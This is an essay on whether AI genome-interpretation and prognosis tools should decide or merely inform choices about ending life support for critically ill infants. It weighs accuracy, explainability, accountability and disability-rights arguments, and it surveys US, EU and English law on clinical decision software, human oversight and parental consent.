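Another argument for AI authority is that specialists are scarce. If no geneticist is available overnight, the alternative to following the AI may be a tired neonatologist's guess. Experts also disagree with each other. In Germany, breast cancer screening automatically gets a second reader, partly because doctors' readings vary so much (Kempt and Nagel, 2022, *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*).

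Software also varies. Sen and colleagues describe a study, GEMINI, in which a gene panel and a whole-genome test disagreed on 27% of diagnoses. Many of the differences arose because the panel can't detect missing or extra stretches of DNA, but some arose because the two laboratories' algorithms filtered the variants differently or the laboratories judged the same variant differently. If every hospital followed one program, these disagreements would be hidden, but the underlying uncertainty would remain.

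A third argument for letting an AI output settle the decision is that doctors can misuse genetic results. Neonatologists in the vignette experiment became less willing to treat after reading about a VUS, which should not have guided care at all. A program with strict rules would at least apply the same rules to every child. In a commentary on algorithms for ethical decisions, Rahimzadeh (2022) counts fairer procedures among the strongest reasons for developing them, but still wants them to support human decisions, not replace them.

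Hospitals can have the strict rule without the program, because a laboratory can print on its report that a variant of uncertain significance (VUS) is no reason to limit care. Lantos draws the opposite lesson from the same experiment. He thinks many families would be better off throwing genomic results in the trash than changing their child's care because of them. That would be terrible advice for the infant with low blood sugar, but he is right that doctors' misuse of genetic results is a poor reason to give those results more authority.

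### The argument from accuracy

The most serious argument for AI authority is that overriding a more accurate system adds errors. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, expect AI to surpass doctors in accuracy, reliability and knowledge. If it does, they argue, doctors will have a prima facie obligation, meaning one that holds unless something outweighs it, to bring their verdicts into line with the AI's. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

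1. The AI is right more often than the doctor.
2. When the two disagree, the AI is therefore more likely to be right.
3. A doctor should act on the judgement that is most likely to be right.
4. So she should follow the AI.

Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens, whose work Pozzi and colleagues discuss, defend a milder version. They imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that reach different diagnoses with equal confidence. Deferring to the algorithm seems reasonable to them because it has probably learned from several experts, but they worry that the dermatologist can't see how it reached its answer. Overruling a machine can be dangerous. Pozzi and colleagues cite the Smiler, a roller coaster at Alton Towers in England, where five people were seriously injured after a human overruled the computerised safety system.

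Suppose a doctor and an AI each judge whether 100 variants are harmful. The AI is wrong about 10 and the doctor about 20, including 5 that both get wrong. They therefore disagree about 20 variants, and the AI is right about 15 of those. Premise 2 holds in this example, and a doctor with no other information should follow the AI.

But suppose that in 4 of the 5 cases where only the AI is wrong, the doctor has evidence the software never received, such as a normal enzyme test.

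| Policy | Wrong answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always go with the doctor | 20 |
| Always go with the AI | 10 |
| Go with the AI unless the doctor has evidence it lacked | 6 |

When there are only two possible answers, overriding the AI reduces errors if the doctor is right in more than half of the cases she overrides. The argument from accuracy is therefore sound against doctors who override on a hunch, but not against those who override because of evidence the AI didn't have. But doctors may see "new evidence" whenever they dislike an answer, and automation bias may stop them from using such evidence when they do have it. A hospital could find out which happens by recording the reason for each override and checking later who was right.

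Premise 1 also depends on what the accuracy figure measures. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that even a very accurate test produces many false positives when it covers very many genes. If software is wrong about 1 healthy gene in 1,000 and checks 4,000 genes, it will produce about four false alarms per child. Describing it as "99.9% accurate" would therefore be badly misleading about the girl, because that figure applies to each gene separately.

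### From the variant to the ventilator

With these limits, the argument can justify deferring to an AI on whether a variant is pathogenic. The answer doesn't depend on what anyone wants, and later evidence can show which judgments were right, so researchers can measure how often the AI and the experts are wrong.

Nobody can measure accuracy this way when the question is whether to prolong a life. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss infants for whom continuing and stopping treatment are both within the zone of parental discretion. If both choices are reasonable, there is no correct answer to check against, so an AI that recommends ending life support can't be "95% accurate" the way a variant classifier can. Like the Dutch system for adults, it could at best predict what other doctors would choose.

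The prognosis lies in between. How the girl's disease will develop is a matter of fact, and a very good AI might one day predict it better than her neurologist. Even then, the prediction would supply only one of the numbers that the decision needs. Let *p* be the probability that a bleak prognosis is correct. If it is, ending life support spares her suffering, and we can call that gain *G*. If it is wrong, ending life support takes away a life she would have valued, a loss *L*. Ending it is the better choice only if

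*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, which means *p* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *G*)

Suppose one family considers the loss 4 times as bad as the gain is good, so their threshold is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. For another family the loss is 20 times as bad, and the threshold is 20 ÷ 21, or about 95%. If the AI's estimate of *p* is 90% and both families accept it, the first will stop treatment and the second will continue, and neither has made a mistake. If the estimate were 99%, both would stop, so better predictions can lead families to the same decision. But some parents believe that no amount of suffering could justify ending their child's life, and no value of *p* will reach their threshold.

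Real parents don't think in ratios. The formula only shows that the AI can estimate *p*, while *G* and *L* have to come from somewhere else. *A riddle, wrapped in a mystery, inside an enigma* similarly divides the work of shared decision-making. The doctor is responsible for the scientific evidence and how it applies to the patient, while the goals and values come from the patient. Parents have to speak for a small child's goals and values.

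A program's treatment recommendations also depend on a value judgment about which outcomes matter. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* notes that most such algorithms recommend the treatment that maximises life expectancy, although a patient may prefer less pain. Intensive care software could instead be biased against prolonging life if its developers counted only survival without disability as a success.

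Pozzi and colleagues show how hard such values are to spot. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The software recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor prefers to watch and wait, partly because the patient is afraid of bleeding again. Both recommendations are cautious, the software's about the clot and the doctor's about the bleeding, and neither will look like a value judgement in the patient's file.

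Parents could tell the program what they value, and the Dutch system already includes the wishes of the patient or family. But parents often discover what they can accept only as they talk about it and watch their child. Wilkinson and colleagues concede that parents may find it extremely hard to say in advance what information would change their minds, and those who can say it clearly hardly need a program to draw the conclusion for them.

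### Are parents owed reasons?

Part of the case against AI authority would remain even if the AI were always right about the facts. The argument is that anyone who proposes to end a child's life support owes the parents reasons they can challenge, and that an AI's output provides none. Kempt and Nagel defend the claim that AI output provides no reasons. They argue that two doctors who disagree can each explain how they weighed the evidence, and either can change their mind, while a diagnostic system responds only to data and not to arguments.

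Some tools show which features most influenced an AI's answer, but Kempt and Nagel object that the doctor then has to interpret those features using her own assumptions. Bjerring and Busch think doctors may be obliged to follow accurate black-box systems, but they argue that such systems conflict with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and deliberate together.

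A good reply to the demand for explanation is that medicine has never met it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium steadies mood. The philosopher Alex John London uses such examples to argue that careful testing matters more than explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simple models a "lethal prejudice", because patients will suffer if doctors insist on a simpler model when a black box is more accurate. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, answer that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret to more accurate black boxes. This is a practical problem for London's argument, since an accurate system can't help patients if doctors refuse to use it.

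London's argument also supports AI authority over life support less than it may seem to, because he wants hospitals to use each system only for the exact task it was tested on. One neural network learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, which was true only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The network could predict who would die under the usual care, but if a hospital had used it to decide who needed care, people would have died. A hospital would make the same mistake if it used a ranker tested on finding the right gene to decide whether a child should be on a ventilator.

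Gerdes takes a middle position in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, arguing that rigorous validation of the model provides part of the explanation patients need. The girl's parents might well accept "this program was right in 97 of 100 children like yours" as a reason. They could ask who tested it and whether those children really were like theirs, but a track record gives them nothing specific to their daughter that they could discuss.

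Genome interpretation is easier to check than many other uses of AI. The Rotterdam *KCNQ2* variant was classified as pathogenic on evidence worth 11 points, of which computer prediction supplied one. A second geneticist could challenge any item of that evidence without knowing how the prediction program works. An AI that recommended ending life support would have no comparable list of evidence unless its developers built one. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI whose output can't be explained.

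Kempt and Nagel were also writing before systems such as DeepRare began to give reasons in ordinary language. A doctor can now object to a language model's diagnosis and get an answer. This weakens Kempt and Nagel's claim that machines don't respond to arguments, but the model still isn't equivalent to a colleague, because it may change its answer after a bad objection that sounds confident, or produce a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis. Its stated reasons are useful mainly because somebody can check them against what is known about the child.

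### What should happen when they disagree?

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a doctor must ask another doctor when the AI's diagnosis contradicts hers, but not when it matches. The rule saves specialists' time and leaves every contested diagnosis to people who can explain it.

The rule misses errors that the doctor and the AI share. In the example of the 100 variants, it would send the 20 disagreements to a second doctor, but not the 5 variants that both the doctor and the AI got wrong. Pozzi and colleagues cite research in which this is called "false confirmation", and warn that it can make doctors more confident in a mistake. It is especially likely in genetics, where the geneticist and the program may have relied on the same database entry. A second person should examine the diagnosis before anyone ends a child's life support because of it, even if the doctor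 and the AI agree.

Pozzi and colleagues also point out that finding a second doctor takes time, and that doctor may suggest a third answer. They argue that neither the doctor's judgment nor the software's output should automatically prevail. In their example, the doctor considers the output without simply following it, and may choose a shorter course of blood thinners with a lower risk of bleeding. Disagreement with the software can also prompt her to repeat a test or look for evidence she had not considered.

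This works less well for life support, which can't be given at half dose. The closest equivalent is a time-limited trial, during which the laboratory can test the parents' blood and the neurologist can watch how the girl's seizures develop. Pozzi and colleagues advise against any standard protocol for disagreements because their causes vary so much. They are probably right about most treatment, but a team deciding overnight needs a default. Continuing life support while somebody investigates is a good one, unless the child is suffering in a way the doctors can't relieve.

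### Who answers for the death?

Suppose the girl dies after her parents and doctors end life support, and a year later the laboratory finds that her variant is harmless. Her parents will want to know who decided, and why. An AI can't give them a meaningful answer. Kempt and Nagel distinguish between behaving and acting. A machine's behaviour may be very precise, but only somebody who acts for reasons can be responsible for the result.

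Kempt and Nagel imagine a doctor who asks a colleague for a second opinion. The colleague, who has an excellent record, disagrees with her but dies in an accident before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel think the first doctor may not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, despite the colleague's record, because the colleague can no longer answer for it. They think the same applies to an AI diagnosis that contradicts the doctor's.

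The example is not entirely convincing. Many doctors would take the dead colleague's opinion seriously, and some would change their diagnosis because of it. But a doctor who changed her diagnosis would be making the new one herself, and she would have to defend it. The same applies if an AI's record persuades her.

Kempt and Nagel also discuss the objection that society already tolerates harm that is nobody's fault. Regulators approve drugs whose side effects nobody can fully predict, and injured patients rely on institutional rules for compensation. An AI with a certified error rate could be treated the same way. That may be good enough for a wrong vitamin dose. But the girl's parents could be compensated and still not know why the doctors trusted the result, or whether anyone had examined their daughter first.

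Blaming the doctor at the bedside for everything would be unfair. She didn't choose the software, and she may have had ten minutes to decide and no geneticist to consult. People should answer for what they had the power, knowledge and time to do. The laboratory, the geneticist and the intensive care doctors can each answer for their own step. The hospital's managers should answer for buying a system without employing anyone who could question it, and the developer for its accuracy claims. Parents consent to the decision, but they relied on all these people and should not be blamed.

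If hospitals don't settle this beforehand, doctors may defer to the AI to protect themselves. A doctor who follows the AI and turns out to be wrong can point to the software, but one who wrongly overrides it can't. A doctor who privately thinks the girl could recover might therefore go along with a bleak output. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that doctors are legally exposed either way. It cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, which reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Sokol advises doctors to make sure they can justify accepting or rejecting an output on grounds other than that the system produced it, and to write those grounds down, which would also give the girl's parents the start of an explanation.

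### Errors that can't be undone, and errors that repeat

A child's death can't be undone if an AI output proves wrong, which seems to count heavily against letting that output settle the decision. Lantos recounts a story that Katherine Callahan, the neonatologist behind the vignette experiment, tells about her own family. Early in a pregnancy, her mother tested positive for toxoplasmosis, an infection that can harm a fetus, and ended the pregnancy. Weeks later, a confirmatory test came back negative. Ending a pregnancy and ending a child's life support raise different moral questions, but a family that acts on an unconfirmed genome report also risks making an irreversible choice because of a false result.

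It is reasonable to require more certainty for ending life support than for continuing it, especially when a single blood test could supply the missing evidence. Doctors who continue treatment too long can still stop, but they can't reverse a death. Even so, "when in doubt, wait" can't be an absolute rule, because those who favour acting sooner can fairly reply that a child's suffering is irreversible too, and she may spend weeks in pain while the adults wait to be certain.

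A single system can also repeat the same mistake in many hospitals. Suppose 40 children in 40 hospitals carry the same harmless variant. If each hospital's laboratory judges it independently and has a 5% chance of calling it pathogenic, about 2 of the 40 children will get a wrong report. If all 40 hospitals use one program with the same 5% chance of error, the expected number is also 2, but there is a 95% chance that every report is right and a 5% chance that all 40 are wrong. When laboratories work independently, the 38 correct reports would soon lead somebody to doubt the 2 wrong ones, whereas a shared program's reports all agree even when they are wrong, and people can mistake that agreement for confirmation.

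A developer can correct a shared program everywhere at once, while 40 laboratories might need years to catch up. But the correction will come too late for any child who has already died because of the original report. The worry about shared software is therefore a reason to keep some laboratories working with different methods, rather than a reason to avoid shared software altogether.

### Does a genetic label make a life seem worth less?

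Critics who argue from disability rights say a genetic label can do harm even when it is correct. In their view, the label leads people to focus on the diagnosis instead of the child. People without disabilities then imagine life with the condition, often knowing little about anyone who has it, and underestimate how good that life can be. They think AI makes the problem worse by giving more labels to more children, sooner.

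Callahan's grandparents had a baby with hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. Doctors predicted severe impairment, and he went to an institution, as was standard at the time. He lived for many years in a group home, apart from his family. The doctors may have been right about the impairment, but the prediction alone did not justify taking him away from his parents. Lantos believes that in trisomy 13 and 18, a poor prognosis has led to preventable deaths.

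Wilkinson and colleagues discuss a baby born at 24 weeks who has a severe infection and a dangerous bowel disease. A test of the umbilical cord blood shows a small genetic deletion linked to autism and schizophrenia. They think that for some critically ill infants such information may matter to the parents' decision about surgery and intensive care, and that an added risk of mental illness or cognitive impairment could tip the balance for some. These critics would probably be alarmed, and they and many autistic adults would ask why a chance of autism should count at all when a baby's life is at stake.

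The article sets limits that answer part of the criticism. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that doctors should look for such prognostic information only if there is already a genuine question about whether to continue life support, and not in a mildly premature baby or one with an easily treatable malformation. They also compare genetic findings with a severe brain haemorrhage on an ultrasound scan, which many doctors and parents already accept as a reason to limit treatment. Wilkinson and colleagues consider it reasonable to give parents genetic results that indicate long-term problems at least as severe as those indicated by such a haemorrhage.

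Comparing a genetic prediction with a scan is a useful test for bias. If doctors would continue treatment after a scan that predicted a certain disability, they should not stop because a gene predicts the same one. A raised risk of autism would clearly fail this test as a reason to stop treatment. But the test can't detect prejudice that affects both cases equally, such as when doctors are too pessimistic about both scans and genes.

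Wilkinson and colleagues describe a critically ill infant with severe liver disease, whose genome showed a variant linked to progressive neurological decline. The finding contributed to a decision not to transplant a liver. It was relevant if the child would have died of the brain disease anyway, since the operation would have brought pain and little benefit, but refusing only because the doctors expected an intellectual disability would have been discrimination. If an AI report gave only "poor neurological prognosis", the doctors could not tell from it whether the child was likely to die of the brain disease or live with a disability.

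The reply to the disability critique is that withholding a prognosis from parents can be cruel. Wilkinson and colleagues mention a newborn whose seizures did not respond to any drug. His doctors ended life support after five weeks of intensive care, and sequencing then showed a genetic disease already known to be lethal. An earlier result might have spared him most of those weeks. Sen and colleagues list recognizing probably futile treatment early among the main benefits of testing, since parents may otherwise live with "inappropriate hope" or "needless guilt".

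Both sides are right about some children. A newborn with a disease that will kill him within weeks, whatever anyone does, loses little from a label and may gain a gentler death. The label is much more dangerous for a child who would live for decades with a disability, because the decision then depends on what other people think of such a life. Before her parents decide, they should be able to meet families of children with the same condition, if there are any, not just read a list of what those children can't do. A program that names a disease and gives its average survival can't replace that meeting.

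### What do parents want from AI?

Pozzi and colleagues cite a questionnaire at one centre which suggests that patients accept medical AI more readily when a human makes the final decision. Parents of a critically ill child might answer differently. Some might find comfort in an impartial system when they can't bear to feel that the choice was theirs. Others might be horrified to learn that software had any part in it. Sen and colleagues report that parents had overwhelmingly positive impressions of rapid sequencing in intensive care, whether or not it produced a diagnosis, but this doesn't mean that parents want an algorithm to decide what care their child receives after the test.

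Lantos retells another of Callahan's stories, about a meeting between geneticists, neonatologists and the parents of a baby with a new genetic diagnosis. When the father asked about his child's future, the doctors told him that no data existed to answer his questions. On his way out, he threw all the printed information about the diagnosis into the trash. A language model might well have given him a confident, sympathetic answer based on a few published cases, and he might have preferred that to the doctors' honesty, at least at first. Hospitals could ask parents before the test what they expect from AI, and explain then that there are some questions neither the doctors nor the software can answer.

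## What do the law and regulators require?

Whatever part parents want AI to play in their child's care, the law limits what a hospital can let it do. Separate laws cover the software, the people who supervise it and the decision about the child. Lawmakers wrote many of these laws to address other problems, so applying them to an AI genome report takes some guesswork.

### May a hospital use the software?

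In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Congress exempted some "clinical decision support" software in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the exemption. According to the text reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), exempt software has to meet all four of these criteria:

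1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a "pattern" from a system that measures such signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or advises a health professional without replacing her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis for its advice, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

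Most genome software fails the first criterion because the FDA counts DNA sequences and lists of variants as patterns, even if other software has already filtered the lists. In its guidance, the FDA gives the example of a program that reads a patient's variant list and recommends approved treatments, which it considers a device. The table applies the same reasoning to other tools.

| Software | What it reads | Likely position |
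|---|---|---|
| A ranker such as GEM | Variants and signs | Device |
| A language model used like o3 in the Boston study | A filtered table of variants | Device, if a company markets it for diagnosis |
| A language model that suggests diagnoses to doctors | Signs only | Possibly exempt, if the doctor can check its reasons and has time to |
| A program that suggests treatments to doctors | The laboratory's signed report | Unclear |
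| A program that advises parents about treatment | Anything | Device, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals |

It is unclear whether the FDA exempts software that uses a signed genome report, because the agency's examples differ. The guidance exempts software that takes a woman's *BRCA1* status from her medical record and suggests more frequent mammograms. It also exempts software that matches a lung cancer mutation with drugs, but specifies that an FDA-authorised test found the mutation. Most genome tests for critically ill children lack that authorisation.

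Software can also lose its exemption if it is used for urgent decisions. The FDA says that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the fourth criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. Automation bias also increases when people must act quickly, according to the guidance. The January 2026 version moved most of this reasoning from the third criterion to the fourth, as Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* explains, but urgent use still counts against an exemption.

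The FDA sets no general time limit for what counts as time-critical, although Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) gives the example of advice that needs a response within 24 hours. Advice about a child's ventilator tonight would clearly be time-critical. If the family is meeting the doctors next week, a developer could argue that its software is not time-critical, but software that analyses variants would still fail the first criterion.

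Cooley also criticizes the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article published by an aeronautics institute. The criticism of the citation is fair, but the concern is sound because newer experiments, such as the one by Jabbour and colleagues, have found the same problem in clinicians.

In 2022 the FDA wanted exempt software to offer several options. Under its January guidance, it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria for exemption. This change makes little difference to genome software, which usually fails those other criteria.

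A device is not illegal, but its maker may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it.

### A test that a laboratory makes for itself

The FDA's position is less clear when a laboratory develops its own test, as many genetics laboratories do. In May 2024, the agency issued a rule that treated these laboratory-developed tests as devices. A federal court in Texas struck it down on 31 March 2025. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) then removed the words "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" from the regulations.

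According to Coen, Kelly and Rich (2025), in *The Future Of Lab-Test Regs After FDA Rescinds Rule*, the court held that the FDA had no authority to regulate lab-developed tests as devices at all. CLP's *FDA Withdraws Final Rule Regulating Lab-Developed Tests* describes the withdrawal as a return to "enforcement discretion", the FDA's old practice of claiming authority over these tests and mostly not using it. That may understate the change, because enforcement discretion requires the authority that the court said the FDA lacks.

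A hospital laboratory that writes its own ranking program and uses it only in its own genome test can argue that the program is part of a test the FDA has no authority to regulate. A company that sells a similar program to laboratories is selling a product, so the ruling probably doesn't protect it. The same algorithm could therefore need the FDA's permission in one hospital but not in another, although a wrong answer would be equally dangerous for the child in both.

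The FDA's central estimate is that losing the rule deprives the public of about $3.7 billion a year in benefits and saves about $1.4 billion in costs. The agency admits that the ranges around these figures overlap, so the rule's costs might have exceeded its benefits.

Laboratories still have to follow the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), a 1988 federal law whose regulations make the laboratory director responsible for the quality of testing. The director must ensure that reports contain the information doctors need to interpret them, and that someone is available to discuss the results. The regulations do not generally require the director to sign each genetic report personally. Signature requirements usually come from accreditation and professional standards, which let either the director or a qualified colleague sign.

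Under CLIA, inspectors check whether a laboratory tests reliably, but they do not judge whether a variant causes the disease named in the report. The regulations also set no minimum time for reviewing a report before signing it, so a geneticist who approves an AI classification in ten minutes may be complying fully.

The FDA may eventually write separate rules for language models. It published a discussion paper in August 2026. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the paper rates software by what it does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by the harm a wrong output could cause. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) adds that telling the user to consult a doctor would not make an output less directive. Under the proposal, tests of software that takes actions would also look for human checkpoints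 before irreversible actions. Such checkpoints would suit intensive care well, but the paper is neither guidance nor draft guidance. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

### Diagnostic devices in Europe

The European Union's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) covers tests on blood and other samples, including the software that interprets them. It puts human genetic tests in class C, the second highest of four risk classes. Before selling one, a manufacturer therefore needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices. Many older tests have until the end of 2028 to comply if they meet certain conditions.

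Hospitals don't need the certificate for a test they make and use themselves, but they must meet the regulation's basic safety and performance requirements, run a quality system and document what they did. From the end of 2030, they must also justify why no equivalent commercial test would meet their patients' needs. A laboratory that assembles its own chain of callers and rankers, as the one in Rotterdam did, would probably rely on this exemption.

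The IVDR also requires that people who have a genetic test for medical purposes, or their legal representatives, receive relevant information about the test's nature and implications. The parents of the girl with seizures would receive this information, but the regulation does not require anyone to tell them that an AI ranked her variants.

### Must somebody be able to override it?

American federal law has no general rule that a doctor must be able to override medical AI. The FDA's fourth criterion comes closest, but it only determines which software is exempt. The EU's AI Act goes further. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The person in charge must be able to:

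- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the hospital itself to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles cover much of what a real override needs. But they set no minimum time for reviewing an output and don't require anyone to approve each output before it takes effect. A laboratory system that releases its classification at 6 p.m. unless a geneticist objects might comply, provided she has a real opportunity to stop it.

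These duties don't apply to medical devices yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The later date therefore applies to a commercial genome ranker. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* confirms that the high-risk rules still cover diagnostic devices, which had been in doubt during the negotiations.

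Article 14 may not cover some genome software even then. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* notes that the 2028 date applies to devices that a notified body must assess. A hospital's in-house test doesn't need that assessment, so on a plain reading the AI inside it is not high-risk by this route. Software on sale before August 2028 is also exempt unless its design changes significantly. However, the original Act set a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which could include public hospitals.

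The duties themselves could also change. The Omnibus limits certain requirements of the AI Act where the device regulations already protect patients at least as well, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements. If it decides that the device regulations already cover human oversight, Article 14 might add less for genome software than its wording suggests.

### When a score is the decision

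The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Ending a child's life support is significant enough, but a doctor always makes the final decision, so a hospital might assume that Article 22 never applies.

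A judgment about loans makes that assumption risky. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, but it refused to give details and said that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The court reasoned that people would otherwise lose their protection, because the bank often can't explain the score and the agency can say it didn't make the decision.

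A laboratory and an intensive care unit can divide their work in much the same way. The laboratory has the evidence for the classification, and the doctors who use the classification may be unable to explain it. No court seems to have applied the judgment to a variant report, but three versions of such a report show where the judgment might matter.

| How the report reaches the doctors | What the doctors do | Is it a solely automated decision? |
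|---|---|---|
| A geneticist examines the evidence and signs | Weigh it with the child's condition | No |
| A geneticist approves it in ten minutes, without seeing the evidence | Follow it | Arguable |
| The software releases it without review | Follow it almost every time | Probably |

The second version is arguable because European data protection authorities say that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The judgment gives no percentage for "draws strongly", but the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. Two invented hospitals compared doctors' first views with the AI's, and the one that followed the AI in 85% of disagreements would have more reason for legal concern than the one that did so in 25%.

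A variant report also differs from a credit score in ways that could help the hospital. The ruling concerned contracts, and a doctor usually knows much more about her patient than a bank knows about a borrower. If she continues life support despite a bleak report because the girl's seizures are easing, she is clearly not just passing on the laboratory's result.

If Article 22 did apply, the hospital would need either explicit consent or a law allowing solely automated decisions for reasons of substantial public interest, because genetic and health data receive extra protection. It would also need suitable safeguards. Parents who agreed to sequencing have not necessarily agreed to automated decisions. A recital, part of the regulation's non-binding explanatory text, adds that such decisions should not concern children.

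The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. The new wording makes "meaningful human involvement" in a decision the explicit test and keeps stricter limits for health and genetic data.

### Who decides for the child in England?

In England, parents normally give consent for a young child's treatment. If they and the doctors can't agree about life support, the hospital can ask the High Court to decide. The judge must choose what is in the child's best interests, considering factors such as the child's medical condition, pain, emotional life and relationships. Judges start from a strong presumption in favour of prolonging life, but other considerations can outweigh it.

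The best-known case, that of Charlie Gard, began with a genetic diagnosis. Charlie was born in August 2016 and became ill within weeks. By autumn he was on a ventilator at Great Ormond Street Hospital, and a test found that he had inherited a faulty copy of the gene *RRM2B* from each parent. The faults caused a severe form of mitochondrial DNA depletion syndrome, which deprives cells of energy. He could not breathe unaided or move his limbs.

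His parents wanted to take him to the United States for nucleoside therapy, which supplies building blocks for mitochondrial DNA. Doctors had given it to patients with a fault in another gene, *TK2*, but nobody had tried it for *RRM2B* disease, even in mice. Great Ormond Street was at first willing to consider the treatment and began preparing a request to an ethics committee. But after Charlie had prolonged seizures, his doctors concluded that his brain was badly damaged and that the therapy would be futile.

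Mr Justice Francis ruled in April 2017 that the hospital could withdraw ventilation and give Charlie palliative care. The American specialist who offered the therapy accepted that it was unlikely to reverse structural brain damage. Charlie's parents appealed, arguing that a court should overrule parents only if their choice would cause the child significant harm. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument, and the Supreme Court and the European Court of Human Rights refused to intervene. The parents ended their legal fight in July after new scans showed severe muscle damage, and Charlie died on the 28th.

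Everyone in court accepted the genetic diagnosis, so a more accurate AI variant call would not have changed the decision. The hospital already knew about the *RRM2B* diagnosis when it considered the experimental treatment, and it changed its mind because of the seizures. The judge had to decide what the therapy could achieve for this child and how continuing would harm him.

The case also shows that English law protects parents' choices less than the zone of parental discretion suggests. Once a dispute reaches court, the judge decides which option is best for the child, not whether the parents' choice is reasonable. Parents who want to continue ventilation may lose even if some doctors elsewhere would have supported them. But the court must make its own judgement, so a finding by a hospital or its software that a disease is untreatable does not settle the dispute.

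### Who decides for an infant in the United States?

American states set most of the rules on parental consent and neglect, but a federal law covers infants with life-threatening conditions. Its origins lie in the 1982 death of "Baby Doe", a boy with Down syndrome in Indiana whose parents refused an operation to open his blocked esophagus. The federal government responded with a rule based on a law against disability discrimination. A federal district court struck down the first version in 1983, and the Supreme Court struck down a revised one in 1986. By then Congress had passed the Child Abuse Amendments of 1984, which remain the basis of the law.

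To receive certain federal grants, a state must have procedures for responding to reports that a hospital is withholding "medically indicated treatment" from an infant. This means treatment that would be most likely to improve or correct all of the infant's life-threatening conditions, in the doctors' reasonable medical judgement. They may withhold it in three situations:

- The infant is chronically and irreversibly comatose.
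- Treatment would merely prolong dying, would not correct all the life-threatening conditions, or would otherwise be futile for survival.
- Treatment would be virtually futile for survival, and giving it would be inhumane.

Even then, doctors must provide appropriate nutrition, hydration and medication.

Expected disability is not one of the three situations, so a prediction from the girl's *KCNQ2* variant that she will survive but never walk or speak would not qualify. A correct diagnosis of a disease that will kill her within weeks might fit one of them. On its face, the law therefore allows parents less discretion than many neonatologists would, since their view of it can include comfort care for a child with a bleak but uncertain outlook. However, the law works through grants and state child protection agencies and does not itself punish doctors, so its practical effect depends on the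 state and the hospital.

The test also depends on "reasonable medical judgement", which is a standard for doctors. Doctors can use an AI output to support that judgement, but if they simply adopted the output, they would struggle to show that they had made a judgement. A 2024 US health department rule bars hospitals receiving federal money from basing treatment decisions on stereotypes about disability or on the belief that a disabled person's life is worth less. A poor "neurological prognosis" on an AI report would not excuse a hospital that did so.

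### Has a court ruled on AI evidence?

No reported judgment in England or the United States seems to decide how much weight AI output should have in a dispute over a child's life support. AI may still have influenced some of these cases, because a genetic report can rely on AI predictors that no one mentions in court.

An English judge would probably hear about the AI through an expert witness. The parents' lawyers could ask her which evidence she had checked herself and whether another laboratory had confirmed the variant. Her testimony would not help the court much if she could only repeat the program's answer.

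In 2025, American judges and lawyers who advise on the federal rules of evidence published a proposal to hold machine-generated evidence, such as AI output, to the same standard of reliability as expert testimony when a party offers it without an expert. Disputes about children's treatment mostly go to state courts, which have their own rules, but many states model theirs on the federal ones.

### Who is liable for a wrong result?

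Neither following the AI nor overruling it protects a doctor from a negligence claim. English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted as she did, and whether their reasons withstand logical scrutiny. Few doctors have enough experience with genome AI to establish normal practice. A doctor would find it hard to defend ending life support on an unconfirmed result that a blood test from the father could have refuted. Doctors must also tell parents about risks that matter to them, which would probably include the risk that the diagnosis is wrong.

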